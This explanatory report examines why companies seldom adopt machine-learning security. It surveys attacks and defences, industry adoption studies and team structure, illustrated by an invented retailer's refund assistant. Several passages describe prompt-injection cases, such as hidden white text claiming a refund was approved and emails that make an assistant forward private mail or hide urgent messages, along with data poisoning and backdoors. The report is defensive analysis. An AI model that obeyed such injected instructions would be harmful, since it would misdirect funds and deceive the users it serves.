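# Organisational factors in companies' adoption of machine-learning security

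## Attacks on deployed models, the defences, and the people who would install them

Machine-learning security protects a machine-learning model, its data and the system around it from deliberate attack. Companies use these models to filter email, spot fraud, forecast sales and, more recently, answer customers and act on their requests. Unlike ordinary software, which follows rules written by a programmer, a machine-learning model follows patterns learned from data, and an attacker can exploit this through the data, the inputs or the model's answers. Researchers call these attacks, and the study of defences against them, adversarial machine learning.

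Defences exist for most known attacks, but few companies in the available studies run them. This is partly because the defences are imperfect and have drawbacks, and partly because of how companies divide up work, money and responsibility.

This section uses an invented online retailer as an example. The retailer runs a customer-service assistant, which it built on a language model bought from a supplier. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up orders, writes replies and can issue refunds. The retailer also runs a smaller model, which its own staff trained on past refund claims, to score each new claim for fraud. The retailer is a deployer, meaning a company that uses a model in its own product or operations, whoever built the model.

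### Five attacks and the price of resisting them

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. A fraudster might reword a refund claim, or split it in two, until the fraud score drops. Attackers who know the model's inner workings can calculate a very small change that will fool it. Others can send variants and watch the results. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that this typically takes fewer than 1,000 tries with recent techniques. Real attackers often use cruder methods. The taxonomy cites a study that found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

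The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate altered inputs during training and feed them to the model with the correct labels. This takes a lot of computing because they must keep generating new examples as the model changes. It also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The retailer would probably flag more customers as fraudsters by mistake, or miss more actual fraudsters.

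Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. If the retailer retrains its fraud model every month on recent claims, a fraudster can file many small claims that train the model to classify a certain pattern as legitimate, then exploit that pattern later. Attackers tried something similar on Gmail, sending millions of emails to corrupt its spam filter. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a research review by a large international group of experts, cites evidence that 250 malicious documents in the training data can be enough to make a language model misbehave on specific prompts, regardless of its size.

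Engineers can clean the data before training. In one method, they test each record and leave out any that lowers the model's accuracy, which takes a lot of repeated computation. Backdoor poisoning makes a model misbehave only when a trigger appears, and Vassilev and colleagues note that cleaning works less well against it if the attacker has planted only a few well-disguised records.

In model stealing, also called model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy that performs about as well. The copy has commercial value and lets the attacker practise evasion attacks in private. Owners can limit the number of queries and block suspicious ones, though this causes legitimate users some inconvenience. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* describes a version of this defence in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. Classifiers flag several kinds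 of request, including attempts at distillation (training another model on the answers), and the system then refuses the request or passes it to a weaker model. Anthropic warns that these precautions are imperfect and can interfere with legitimate work.

Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In the retailer's case, this could reveal that the person once filed a disputed claim. The simplest version works because a model tends to make smaller errors on records it was trained on. The attacker measures the model's error on the person's record and, if the error is below a threshold, guesses that the record was in the training data.

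Differential privacy, the standard defence, adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the result much. A parameter called ε (epsilon) sets the limit. In the basic definition, if two training sets differ in one person's record, any given result may be at most e^ε times as likely under one set as under the other. At ε = 0.1 the ratio is about 1.1, and an attacker learns almost nothing. More noise gives a smaller ε but a less accurate model, so organisations often choose large values of ε. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release. Taken at face value, that permits a ratio of more than 300 million, which is hardly a guarantee, although the formula describes the worst case and the protection in practice may be much better.

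Prompt injection, the last of the five, matters most for the assistant. An attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. This works because the model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. A customer could write an ordinary complaint about a late parcel and add, in white letters on a white background, that a manager has already approved a full refund. Trying this requires no training in machine learning. Researchers have also shown that an injected email can make an assistant forward private messages to an outsider, or send the same malicious email to everyone in the user's contact list.

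One defence is a filter, often a second model, that reads each incoming email and blocks those that seem to contain instructions. It adds computing and some delay to every message, and it will sometimes block an honest customer's email because it looks odd.

### How often attackers still get through

These defences lower the risk but do not remove it. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers could still bypass a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The figure comes from AI developers' own tests of major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and it counts as "prompt injection" any input designed to get around safeguards. The full report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, published in February 2026, extended the series to August 2025 and again found that the success rate had been falling but was still relatively high.

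A public competition is closer to the retailer's problem. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. An attack counted only if it caused a harmful action and, usually, left no sign of it in the model's reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% per attempt.

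Email is free to send, so an attacker can try many times despite these low success rates. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 5% against the strongest model and 59% against the weakest. Real attempts are not independent, and the contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a fraudster normally cannot. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

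The organisers have since repeated the contest several times. Its scenarios include unintended financial transactions (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), such as fraudulent refunds. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that human contestants' attacks, when reused, succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Their automated attacker did far better. The most robust model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood it in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 tries and in 66% when it had its full budget of 320. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, withstood it in 5% of scenarios or fewer at 150 tries.

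In that experiment, Google DeepMind's team had switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, so the results are for the models alone. The attacker's goal was also a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, which a model has less reason to refuse than an obvious theft. A refund probably falls between the two, since it costs the retailer money but the assistant issues refunds routinely.

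The model a company buys makes a large difference to how often attacks succeed. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models that generate compliance documents and found average attack success rates from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for a small Qwen model. Newer models are not reliably more secure. Each newer Gemini model in the DeepMind experiment did better than the one before, but *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark on which 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, found no consistent advantage for newer or more capable models. GPT-5 was compromised more than three times as often as the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Attacks can also do damage without succeeding. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the hardest models to compromise, but the share of its tasks that it completed properly fell from 75% to about 53% under attack.

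Since any model may fail, another approach, described by Vassilev and colleagues, is to design the system on the assumption that an attacker will at some point control the model's output. The retailer could, for example, have a member of staff approve every refund above a certain amount. The customer would wait longer and the retailer would pay for the reviewer's time. Reviewers also tend to trust automated suggestions too much, as Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 report, so some bad refunds would still pass. The usual advice is to combine several such layers of defence.

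### Who controls what

No single person at the retailer could install all of these defences. Job titles vary, and in a small company one person may do several of these jobs, but the work is typically divided roughly as follows.

| Who | What they control | A defence within their reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Which claims and emails enter the training data, and which records the assistant can look up | Cleaning the training data |
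| Data scientist or AI engineer | How the fraud model trains; the assistant's instructions, tools and filters | Adversarial training, differential privacy, an email filter |
| Product manager | What the assistant may do without a human, and when it launches | Staff approval for large refunds |
| Security team, under the chief information security officer (CISO) | Access rights, logs, response to incidents | Query limits, monitoring, a test by a red team (people assigned to attack the system) |
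| Purchasing department | The choice of supplier and the terms of the contract | Asking for test results before signing |
| Supplier | The language model and its built-in safeguards | Training the model to ignore instructions found in emails |

Staff approval for large refunds is perhaps the simplest defence in the table, and it requires no machine learning. But the AI engineer, who is most likely to understand why it is needed, cannot impose it without the product manager. The supplier can make the model more resistant to attack but does not decide how much money the assistant may pay out.

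### From a known defence to a running one

Several conditions normally have to hold before the retailer has a working defence. Someone has to judge the risk worth addressing, and someone has to be responsible for addressing it. The teams must be able to cooperate, because the engineer's email filter is of little use if nobody in security reads its alerts. They also need time and money. Finally, there has to be a usable defence that the staff can build or the purchasing department can buy.

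These conditions overlap with those practitioners describe. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 people, mostly data scientists and data engineers, about what kept them from defending their models. The answers fell into three groups: little motivation or material for learning about the attacks, an inability to assess the risk, and company structures and goals that favoured other work. The last group included unclear responsibility, isolated teams and a lack of defences ready for production use. The study was small, recruited through a freelancing platform, and selected people with experience of predictive models, which are closer to the retailer's fraud score than to its assistant. The general problem remained in 2026, when Bengio and colleagues wrote that effective safeguards do not ensure safety on their own, because adoption varies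 between developers and between settings.

The conditions are not always necessary. A supplier that hardens its model protects the retailer even if nobody at the retailer has heard of prompt injection, and a law or a large client can force managers to adopt defences when they would otherwise have judged the risk too small.

A company that reports having a defence may mean one of three things. It may have a policy on paper, such as a rule that every AI system must have protection against prompt injection. It may have a defence in operation, such as a filter that reads the retailer's incoming email. Or it may have a defence tested against attack, where a red team that knew about the filter tried to get past it and someone recorded how often it succeeded. Strictly speaking, adoption begins when a defence is in operation, so a policy or plan does not count.

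Testing a defence is harder than operating it. Vassilev and colleagues describe defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. One group of researchers circumvented 13 of them by designing each attack around the specific defence. Defences for language models have failed in the same way. Kurakin and colleagues recount a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted to the defence raised their success rate from nearly zero to over 90% against popular systems. Even a good test goes out of date when new attacks appear or the model changes, and the supplier may decide when a purchased model changes.

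## How many companies defend their models

Researchers mostly ask whether a company has any defence for its models, and seldom whether that defence has survived a test. In studies published between 2020 and 2023, companies usually reported having none. The most recent official figure comes from a UK government survey released in April 2026, in which about a quarter of organisations using or considering AI said they had security practices for it. That question covers much more than the defence of models, so the figure is not evidence that more companies now defend them.

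### Five studies from before 2025

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), which the later studies of practitioners all cite. At each organisation they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Twenty-two organisations said they did not secure their machine-learning systems and three said they did. The other three, all government bodies, gave no usable answer.

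The paper's introduction gives a different count, 25 of 28, which is the sum of the 22 noes and the three non-answers. This barely changes the percentage, from 88% to 89%, but counting only the clear noes against all 28 organisations gives 79%. It is also unclear what the organisations said no to. In the results table, the question is whether they secure their systems today, while the text describes the same 22 as lacking the right tools and looking for guidance. A company could lack the right tools and still do something useful, such as limiting the number of queries.

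Eighteen of the 28 companies had more than 1,000 employees, none was a start-up, and 22 worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and banking, where one would expect better security than average. If anything, the sample should overstate adoption. Microsoft has a stake in the subject, though, since it sells machine-learning services and security products.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, ran an online questionnaire from July to October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who followed the link, 94 finished it, and the team excluded students, leaving 83 respondents. They marked each of 14 protective methods as unfamiliar, familiar or already implemented. Up to half had implemented the more general methods, such as access control, data cleaning and monitoring the model's inputs. Few had used adversarial training or delayed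 the model's answers, and very few had used differential privacy.

The study gives no single adoption rate. The closest figure is 10–20% for four types of attack, but the paper is inconsistent about what this measures. In the text, it is the share of respondents who had carried out such an attack, for example to test a defence, but in the chart's caption it is the share who had defended against one. The caption is more likely to be right because it matches the paper's description of the questionnaire.

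Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. Two multinationals declined to take part after internal risk assessments. The paper dates the interviews to 2019, which must be a mistake, because it also says that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them online. Thirteen people mentioned some kind of defence, and all 13 named ordinary ones such as passwords and encryption. Eight mentioned something that would make an attack on the model itself harder.

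Some of those eight had not meant their measures as defences. One retrained its model on examples the model had been unsure about, just to make it more accurate. Others had a person checking the model's output for reasons unrelated to security. These measures may well hinder an attacker, and since they are in use, they arguably count as adoption. But a company that does not know it has a defence will not test it against attackers, and may remove it to save money.

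*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of the five studies, with 139 respondents from organisations in at least 26 countries. Up to 35 were academics without industry experience. Respondents ticked the measures their organisation used to secure its AI, from a list of documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, a human in the loop, incident response and security testing. Averages in the paper's appendix imply that they ticked about three. The paper does not report how many ticked "mitigations". An organisation that ticked three might have only documentation, guidelines and an incident plan, with nothing protecting the model.

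The lowest figure comes from 21 interviews by Mink and colleagues (2023), in which only one participant had implemented any defence against these attacks. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning. Only one had tested a model against such attacks before release, and none monitored a running model for them. The researchers left security and privacy out of the job advert to avoid attracting people already interested in them, so their participants were probably more typical data scientists than those in the other studies.

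### The position in 2025 and 2026

The UK government has since paid for larger surveys about AI security in general. The *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the first, which consisted of 350 telephone interviews in January and February 2024 with businesses in nine sectors that were using AI or considering it. Of these businesses, 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for AI (IFF Research, 2025).

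The other 53% did not necessarily all have defences. According to the technical report for DSIT's *AI cyber security survey*, interviewers asked about practices in place for the AI a business deployed, or planned for AI it would use in future. About a third of the businesses had plans for AI but were not yet using it, so they could only have described intentions.

The second survey is the 2025/26 edition of the Cyber Security Breaches Survey, an annual study of UK businesses and charities. According to *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*, a summary by the accountants' institute ICAEW, roughly a third of businesses and a quarter of charities were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Around 25% of these organisations had security practices or processes to manage AI risks. The law firm Alston & Bird gives 24% for businesses alone, or about 8% of all UK businesses.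 It also notes that the topic was new to the survey that year, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. In a written answer to the UK Parliament, the government said it was using the findings to decide whether organisations need more guidance.

The fall from 53% with something in place or planned to 25% may reflect the surveys' very different samples. In the 2024 survey, IFF Research found that 90% of businesses had at least one arrangement for governing or managing cyber risk, and 78% had taken some step in the past year to identify such risks. ICAEW reports that in the 2025/26 survey only about 30% of businesses and charities carried out risk assessments of any kind. Many organisations in the later survey do little about security in general, so their record on AI is not especially bad by comparison.

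Industry surveys cover what security staff worry about more than what they have installed. Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, surveyed 300 IT and security professionals online in summer 2025. Google, which sells both AI models and cloud security, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Google Cloud's summary, *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025), reports that 52% of organisations named the exposure of sensitive data as their main security risk, while only 10% named data poisoning. It also reports that over 90% of security teams were testing AI, or planning to use it, for tasks such as detecting threats, but a company could use AI for these tasks without defending its own models.

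Even less is known about agents, systems like the retailer's assistant in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. A 2026 survey of financial companies, with a lead author from the Cloud Security Alliance, found that 62% had deployed agents. Twenty per cent knew of a security incident involving AI, and another 21% were unsure whether they had had one. Anjuna, which sells security software for this purpose, commissioned the survey. The survey's published headline figures do not include the share of agents with a working defence. Respondents who are unsure whether they have had an incident are also unlikely to know how well their defences work.

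*AI Security Readiness*, an undated survey by the cloud security vendor Wiz and Gatepoint Research, had 100 respondents. 87% used AI services in some form, and 31% named a lack of expertise in AI security as their top challenge. The finding about expertise is plausible and fits the academic studies, but Wiz benefits from reporting a gap that its products can fill. "AI services in some form" could also mean anything from a chatbot subscription to a model the company trained itself.

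Recent academic papers add little to the count. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, but the paper gives no adoption rate. It also misdescribes the study by Boenisch and colleagues, a questionnaire with 83 people, as interviews with 72. Appel's literature review (2025), *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, concludes that practitioners' awareness is generally low, but one of its main figures, that 24% of practitioners had heard of none of four common attacks, is from the 2020 questionnaire.

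Mink and colleagues' interview study seems to have no published equivalent for people who build language-model applications or agents, so it is essentially unknown how many companies defend these systems.

### Developers and deployers

Part of the difficulty is that the companies in the older studies could install defences that many of today's deployers cannot. *PromptArmor* (2025), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, sorts existing defences into four groups: those that train the language model to resist injected instructions, those that add a component to detect and block them, those that strengthen the wording of the system's own instructions, and those that apply traditional security mechanisms to the system around the model.

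Training is mainly an option for the company that develops the model, or for a deployer with an open-weight model and the skills to retrain it. The online retailer buys access to its language model from a supplier, so it normally has to choose from the other three groups. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, of which 16 built their models with standard toolkits such as TensorFlow and two built theirs from scratch. These 18 could in principle have used adversarial training. The other ten relied on machine learning as a service, which is closer to the retailer's position with its assistant.

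Some large developers do work on defending their models. Google DeepMind has attacked its own Gemini models with an automated system, and Anthropic runs classifiers around Claude Fable 5. But these are companies' descriptions of their own products, and none of the surveys above gives a separate rate for developers.

Survey answers are hard to interpret because a company that deploys a supplier's model also gets whatever protection the supplier has trained into it. The retailer's manager might say the company has no defence because its staff have installed nothing, when the supplier's training stops most injected emails. Or the manager might say it has one because the supplier advertises its safeguards, even though nothing limits the refunds the assistant can issue.

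### Why the figures differ

The surveys also set very different standards for what counts as a defence.

| Study | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | The organisation's own view that it secures its systems | 3 of 25 |
| Boenisch and colleagues, 2021 | Each of 14 methods, counted separately | Up to half for general methods, few for specialised ones |
| Bieringer and colleagues, 2022 | Anything that makes an attack on the model harder, whatever its purpose | 8 of 15 people |
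| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | Seven kinds of measure, including documentation | About 3 per respondent |
| Mink and colleagues, 2023 | A defence against adversarial machine learning | 1 of 21 people |
| DSIT, 2024 | Security practices specific to AI, in place or planned | 47% had none |
| UK breaches survey, 2025/26, in ICAEW | Practices or processes to manage AI risks | About 25% |

Some of these rates are for people and others are for organisations. The 15 people interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues came from only 11 companies, three of them from the same healthcare start-up, so eight of 15 is a share of interviewees, not companies. The UK surveys also include businesses that are only considering AI and have no model to defend yet, which probably lowers the rate.

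The term "AI security" has at least two meanings. *Closing the AI Confidence Gap* (2026), a report by the analyst firm Futurum Group, separates "workload AI", the applications, models and agents that a company hosts, from "workforce AI", which includes employees' everyday use of AI tools. A retailer might forbid its staff to paste customer records into a public chatbot but have no protection on the assistant that issues refunds. It could still truthfully report that it has practices to manage AI risks. Such answers raise the UK figure, while businesses that are only considering AI lower it, and the published percentages do not show which effect is larger.

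A written policy is often enough for a company to answer yes when a survey asks whether it defends its models. Grosse and colleagues count guidelines as a measure, and Salivio (2026), in *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness*, reports that the latest UK survey still emphasises policy documents, training and certification. Even a defence that is running may do very little. *PromptArmor* uses an ordinary language model to look for injected instructions, which worked well when the model was prompted carefully but was ineffective with simpler prompts. A company could therefore truthfully report having such a filter without being protected.

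### What people can report about their own company

Nearly all these figures are self-reported, and people often misjudge whether their workplace has a defence or has been attacked. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 respondents said that someone had circumvented their AI systems. When asked to describe the worst case, only five described an attack on machine learning, and two of those doubted that it was deliberate. Others described data breaches, a botnet or criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to tell.

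The same problem affects answers about defences. Mink and colleagues interviewed a data scientist in banking who worked on models that clients could query and believed that the company's security team protected them from attacks. This person would probably have answered yes on a questionnaire asking whether the company defended its models, even though the team's general measures would not stop a client from extracting private data through a model's outputs.

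Participants are also likely to miss defences that exist. Another participant, for example, did not know whether the data engineers took any security measures. Interviewing both a developer and a security specialist at each organisation, as Kumar and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

Both surveys may overstate adoption because of who agreed to take part. Boenisch and colleagues did not pay their respondents, and they acknowledge that this may have left them with too many people already interested in the subject. Nine people whom Grosse and colleagues contacted looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or that the topic did not concern them. Such people are probably less likely than average to have defences.

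Interviews allow follow-up questions, so they are better for uncovering misunderstandings and finding out why a defence is missing. If a data scientist explains that nobody was responsible for protecting the model, so nobody did, that is good evidence that this barrier exists, but not of how common it is. Mink and colleagues say they were not trying to measure prevalence. They stopped interviewing when no new themes came up. Bieringer and colleagues used the same rule and heard nothing new after the eighth of their 15 interviews. This suggests that the list of themes is fairly complete for people like those interviewed, but such a list doesn't show whether a problem affects 5% of companies or 80%.

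The samples are also too small for precise percentages. For three organisations with defences out of the 25 that answered in 2020, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 31%. For one in 21, it runs from almost zero to 24%. These intervals assume random sampling, and neither sample was random, so the real uncertainty is larger. A proper count would need a random sample of companies that run a model, questions about specific defences, and someone to check that the defences are switched on.

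## Team structure and the separation of machine-learning and security staff

Practitioners say defences are missing partly because the people who build models seldom work with the people who secure the rest of the company. An attack on a model can involve the work of both groups and of several other departments. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, lists eight groups that may each be responsible for part of the protection: data engineers, model trainers, safety teams, engineers who run models in production, application developers, security teams, compliance officers and human operators. Two hypothetical attacks on the online retailer illustrate how little these groups may know about each other's work.

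### One email through the assistant

Suppose the retailer receives the complaint about a late parcel, and the complaint contains a hidden line of white text claiming that a manager has approved a full refund.

The email first reaches the mail server, where the security team's software checks for malicious attachments, dangerous links and forged senders, and finds none. The team could add a rule against invisible text, but a human reader would never see the white letters, so the team has little reason to add one unless someone has mentioned that a language model now reads this mailbox.

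Next, a short program strips out the formatting and passes plain text to the assistant. The software engineer who wrote it considered colours and fonts clutter. Without formatting, the hidden line looks the same as the rest of the email. The engineer could have deleted invisible text, or marked the whole email as coming from an outsider, a defence mentioned in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems. But nobody had told the engineer that the model might treat a customer's words as the retailer's instructions.

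The supplier's model then processes the text. Suppliers can train a model to resist such instructions. *SecPO* (2026) proposes one training method and reports that training on simulated attacks also protected models against stronger attacks not in the training data. The paper still recommends other layers of defence.

The supplier does not know the retailer's rules, however good the training. *Can AI Judge You?* gives the example of an instruction to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate, which is an attack if it comes from an ordinary evaluator but a valid exception if it comes from an authenticated administrator. Similarly, the retailer's managers sometimes approve refunds, and the customer-service department knows that they always do so in the order system, never by email.

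The assistant now calls the refund tool, which the AI engineer connected. The product manager decided how much the assistant may pay out. A few lines of ordinary code between the assistant and the tool could check the order system for a manager's approval. Some evidence supports putting the check there. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing a secret. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but fixed rules in separate code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

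Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, whose verification tools the paper recommends. A known secret is easier to recognise than an undeserved refund. The retailer's check would work only if the AI engineer knew where managers record their approvals.

Afterwards, the security team's log shows a valid account, a permitted action and an ordinary amount. Finance sees a slightly higher refund total at the end of the month. A customer-service manager would notice at once that nobody had approved the refund, but customer service does not receive the log.

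### One claim through the training pipeline

Another fraudster wants the retailer's fraud model to classify claims for goods delivered to parcel lockers as legitimate. Over several weeks, the fraudster files dozens of small claims for such goods, including one for a broken mug. The table shows what happens to that claim, up to the point where the fraudster profits from it.

| Stage | Who is involved | What they could do | What they do not know |
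|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A customer-service agent, who pays because arguing would cost more than the mug | Report the run of similar claims | Paid claims become training examples |
| Collection | A data engineer, whose program labels every paid, undisputed claim as honest | Limit how many examples can follow one pattern | Agents pay small claims without checking them |
| Training | A data scientist, who retrains the model and finds its accuracy unchanged | Test the model on older claims that staff have checked by hand | The new test claims have the same unreliable labels |
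| Release | An operations engineer, who watches the model's speed and error messages | Compare the new fraud scores with last month's | Lower scores for parcel lockers could mean an attack |
| Loss | An accountant, who writes off a refund for a laptop sent to a parcel locker | Report the loss to the data engineer as an example of fraud | A model scored the claim, and will learn from it |

The security team does not appear in the table because there was no break-in. A security specialist might have asked at the start who could influence the training data, but none of these five people had an obvious reason to consult one.

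Mink and colleagues describe the same problem with backdoor poisoning. The attacker tampers with the data during collection, and engineers have to stop the attack then or during model development, but the damage appears only once the model is in use. Bieringer and colleagues draw each type of attack as an arrow from the step the attacker controls to the step where the attack takes effect. When different teams own these two steps, the team that suffers the damage may be unable to prevent it.

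### How isolated practitioners are

In interviews by Mink and colleagues, several data scientists did not know how their data had been gathered or processed. One received data from a client and simply trained on it. A data engineer knew little about the models colleagues would build with the data. Several participants considered their data safe because it was internal, but did not know whether anyone had taken steps to protect it.

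One participant, a data scientist in banking, trusted the security team to protect the models but had never worked on a project with that team, and described the two groups as living in different worlds. The security team may not have known that anyone was relying on it for this.

The separation was not complete, as some participants had dealt with security teams that inspected their systems and attacked the infrastructure to find weaknesses. These tests covered parts such as the data pipeline and the points where other software connects to the model, but generally did not include attacks on the model itself.

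Mink and colleagues interviewed only machine-learning practitioners. Security staff may know more about the models than the data scientists think, or may have tried to help and been ignored. The participants also came from a freelancing platform, and freelancers probably see less of a company than permanent staff do.

In the start-ups studied by Bieringer and colleagues, participants tended to think about the security of a whole workflow of several connected components rather than a single model. People in companies with fewer than 200 employees probably see more of each other's work. However, the interviewers had asked participants to describe and draw their pipeline before discussing threats, which would encourage anyone to think about the whole workflow.

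Both studies also predate the use of language models as agents. An assistant that can pay refunds involves customer service and finance as well as the technical teams, so more people now need to talk to each other. The 2026 review of vulnerabilities states that responsibility for defences often belongs to different teams, but it is a review of attacks, not a study of how companies work.

### Lack of knowledge as a rival explanation

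Team structure may matter less than it seems, and the problem may be that practitioners don't know enough about the attacks. Interviews by Mink and colleagues provide good evidence of this lack of knowledge. Three participants had covered the subject at university, and all three could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Another participant, whose company let clients send queries to its models, believed that an evasion attack would require breaking into the company's own systems first, although sending queries can be enough.

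In the start-up interviews, too, 12 of the 14 people who completed the background questionnaire had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning, yet the group knew few attacks well. Participants could describe a whole workflow without knowing how someone might attack it. Bringing machine-learning and security teams together will not help much if neither has heard of attacks such as poisoning.

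What people know depends partly on whom they work with. Mink and colleagues' participants relied on colleagues and mentors to recommend courses and papers, and to explain the difficult ones. Their employers ran programming competitions and lunchtime talks to introduce staff to work outside their own projects. No participant reported adversarial machine learning coming up at these events, or anyone from the security team taking part. One data scientist thought most others in the field learned new things mainly at conferences, because the company paid for them.

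Only one of the 21 practitioners, a defence contractor, had colleagues who were experts in both security and machine learning. The contractor was also the only one to recall being assigned a task that explicitly involved adversarial attacks. Practitioners' ignorance of machine-learning security is therefore partly due to team structure, since most had no such colleagues to learn from. However, defence work attracts frequent attacks, which could explain both the contractor's expert colleagues and the assigned task.

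Developers who know about security may also not apply that knowledge if their job does not call for it. Assal and Chiasson (2018) interviewed 13 developers of ordinary software about 15 teams in North America for *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle*. One developer had recently taken an online course on attacks against web applications and tried several testing tools. He never used the tools on his own code because his team did not prioritise security and his employer did not consider it his responsibility.

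Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals to test whether a background in security makes people more concerned about attacks on models. Concern was associated with both education (p = 0.017) and work experience (p = 0.035) in security. The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there were really none. For education and work experience in machine learning, the p-values were 0.101 and 0.056, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

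This is weak evidence. The researchers ran at least six such tests on 12 volunteers, and a standard correction for six tests lowers the threshold to about 0.008, which neither security result meets. The difference between 0.035 and 0.056 is also too small to show that one background matters and the other does not. Even if the association is real, it may exist because people who already worry about attacks are more likely to study security. The survey question was also about concern, which does not necessarily lead anyone to install a defence.

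### Experts and champions in ordinary software teams

Research on ordinary software allows a better comparison between what developers know and whom they can ask. For *From Needs to Actions to Secure Apps?* (2020), Weir, Hermann and Fahl invited 55,000 Android app developers to take a survey in May 2019 and analysed 330 replies. Only 17% of respondents had support from a professional security expert, and about a third of these experts belonged to the development team. The survey also found that 18% had a security champion, defined as a non-expert with a particular interest in security, and 7% had both an expert and a champion.

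Developers in the survey reported how often they used five techniques: threat assessment, checks for outdated components, automated code analysis, code review, and penetration testing, in which outside specialists attack the app to find flaws. Use of these techniques correlated with expert or champion support at r = 0.56 and with developers' own security knowledge at r = 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these correlations shows that support alone could account for about 31% of the variation in use, and knowledge alone for about 7%. Use rose fairly steadily from developers with no support to those with a champion, then an expert, then both.

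This suggests that access to help matters more than personal knowledge, but the comparison is not quite fair. Penetration testing requires outside specialists by definition, and experts can carry out threat assessments themselves, so the use of two of the five techniques partly reflects whether a team has an expert. Developers also rated their own knowledge, a rough measure that tends to weaken any correlation. Weir and colleagues add that experts tend to work on products that need security anyway, so their presence may result from a team's attention to security as much as cause it.

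It is also unclear whether support made the apps safer. The researchers ran automated scanners on the respondents' apps and found slightly more misuse of cryptography where experts or champions were involved. The correlation was only 0.17, and its p-value of 0.016 was just below their threshold of 0.017. The researchers attribute it to experts persuading teams to use more cryptography, which gives the scanners more to flag. The scanners also could not reliably separate a developer's own code from the libraries it used. Still, neither expert support nor use of the five techniques was associated with fewer problems in the apps.

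Assal and Chiasson's interviews show what can go wrong when a team depends on one or two experts. In one company, a single developer had a background in security and tested only the features that colleagues flagged as sensitive, but those colleagues lacked the expertise to know what to flag. In another, developers who knew about security became overloaded because they had to review other people's code as well as do their own work.

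In some of the teams, developers checked whether features worked and a separate group tested security. The usual advice is to consider security at every stage, but that would have meant reassigning people's jobs, which teams typically thought unreasonable. Company size did not explain the differences between teams. The team from the smallest company did much better on security than one from a large enterprise.

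### Central teams, embedded specialists and dedicated AI security teams

A company like the retailer could leave model security to its central security team, place a specialist in the group that builds the assistant, or set up a separate team for AI security.

A central team can see logs from the whole company and already controls access rights. But it may be too far from the model to know what normal behaviour looks like, as with the refund that no manager had approved. What it learns may also not reach the developers. One developer interviewed by Assal and Chiasson knew that testers checked her team's software for security, but could not remember them ever reporting a vulnerability to her.

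An embedded specialist would be more likely to know where managers record approvals, and could ask the data engineer how claims get their labels. Colleagues could also learn from the specialist. But one person can become overloaded, or see only one of the company's models.

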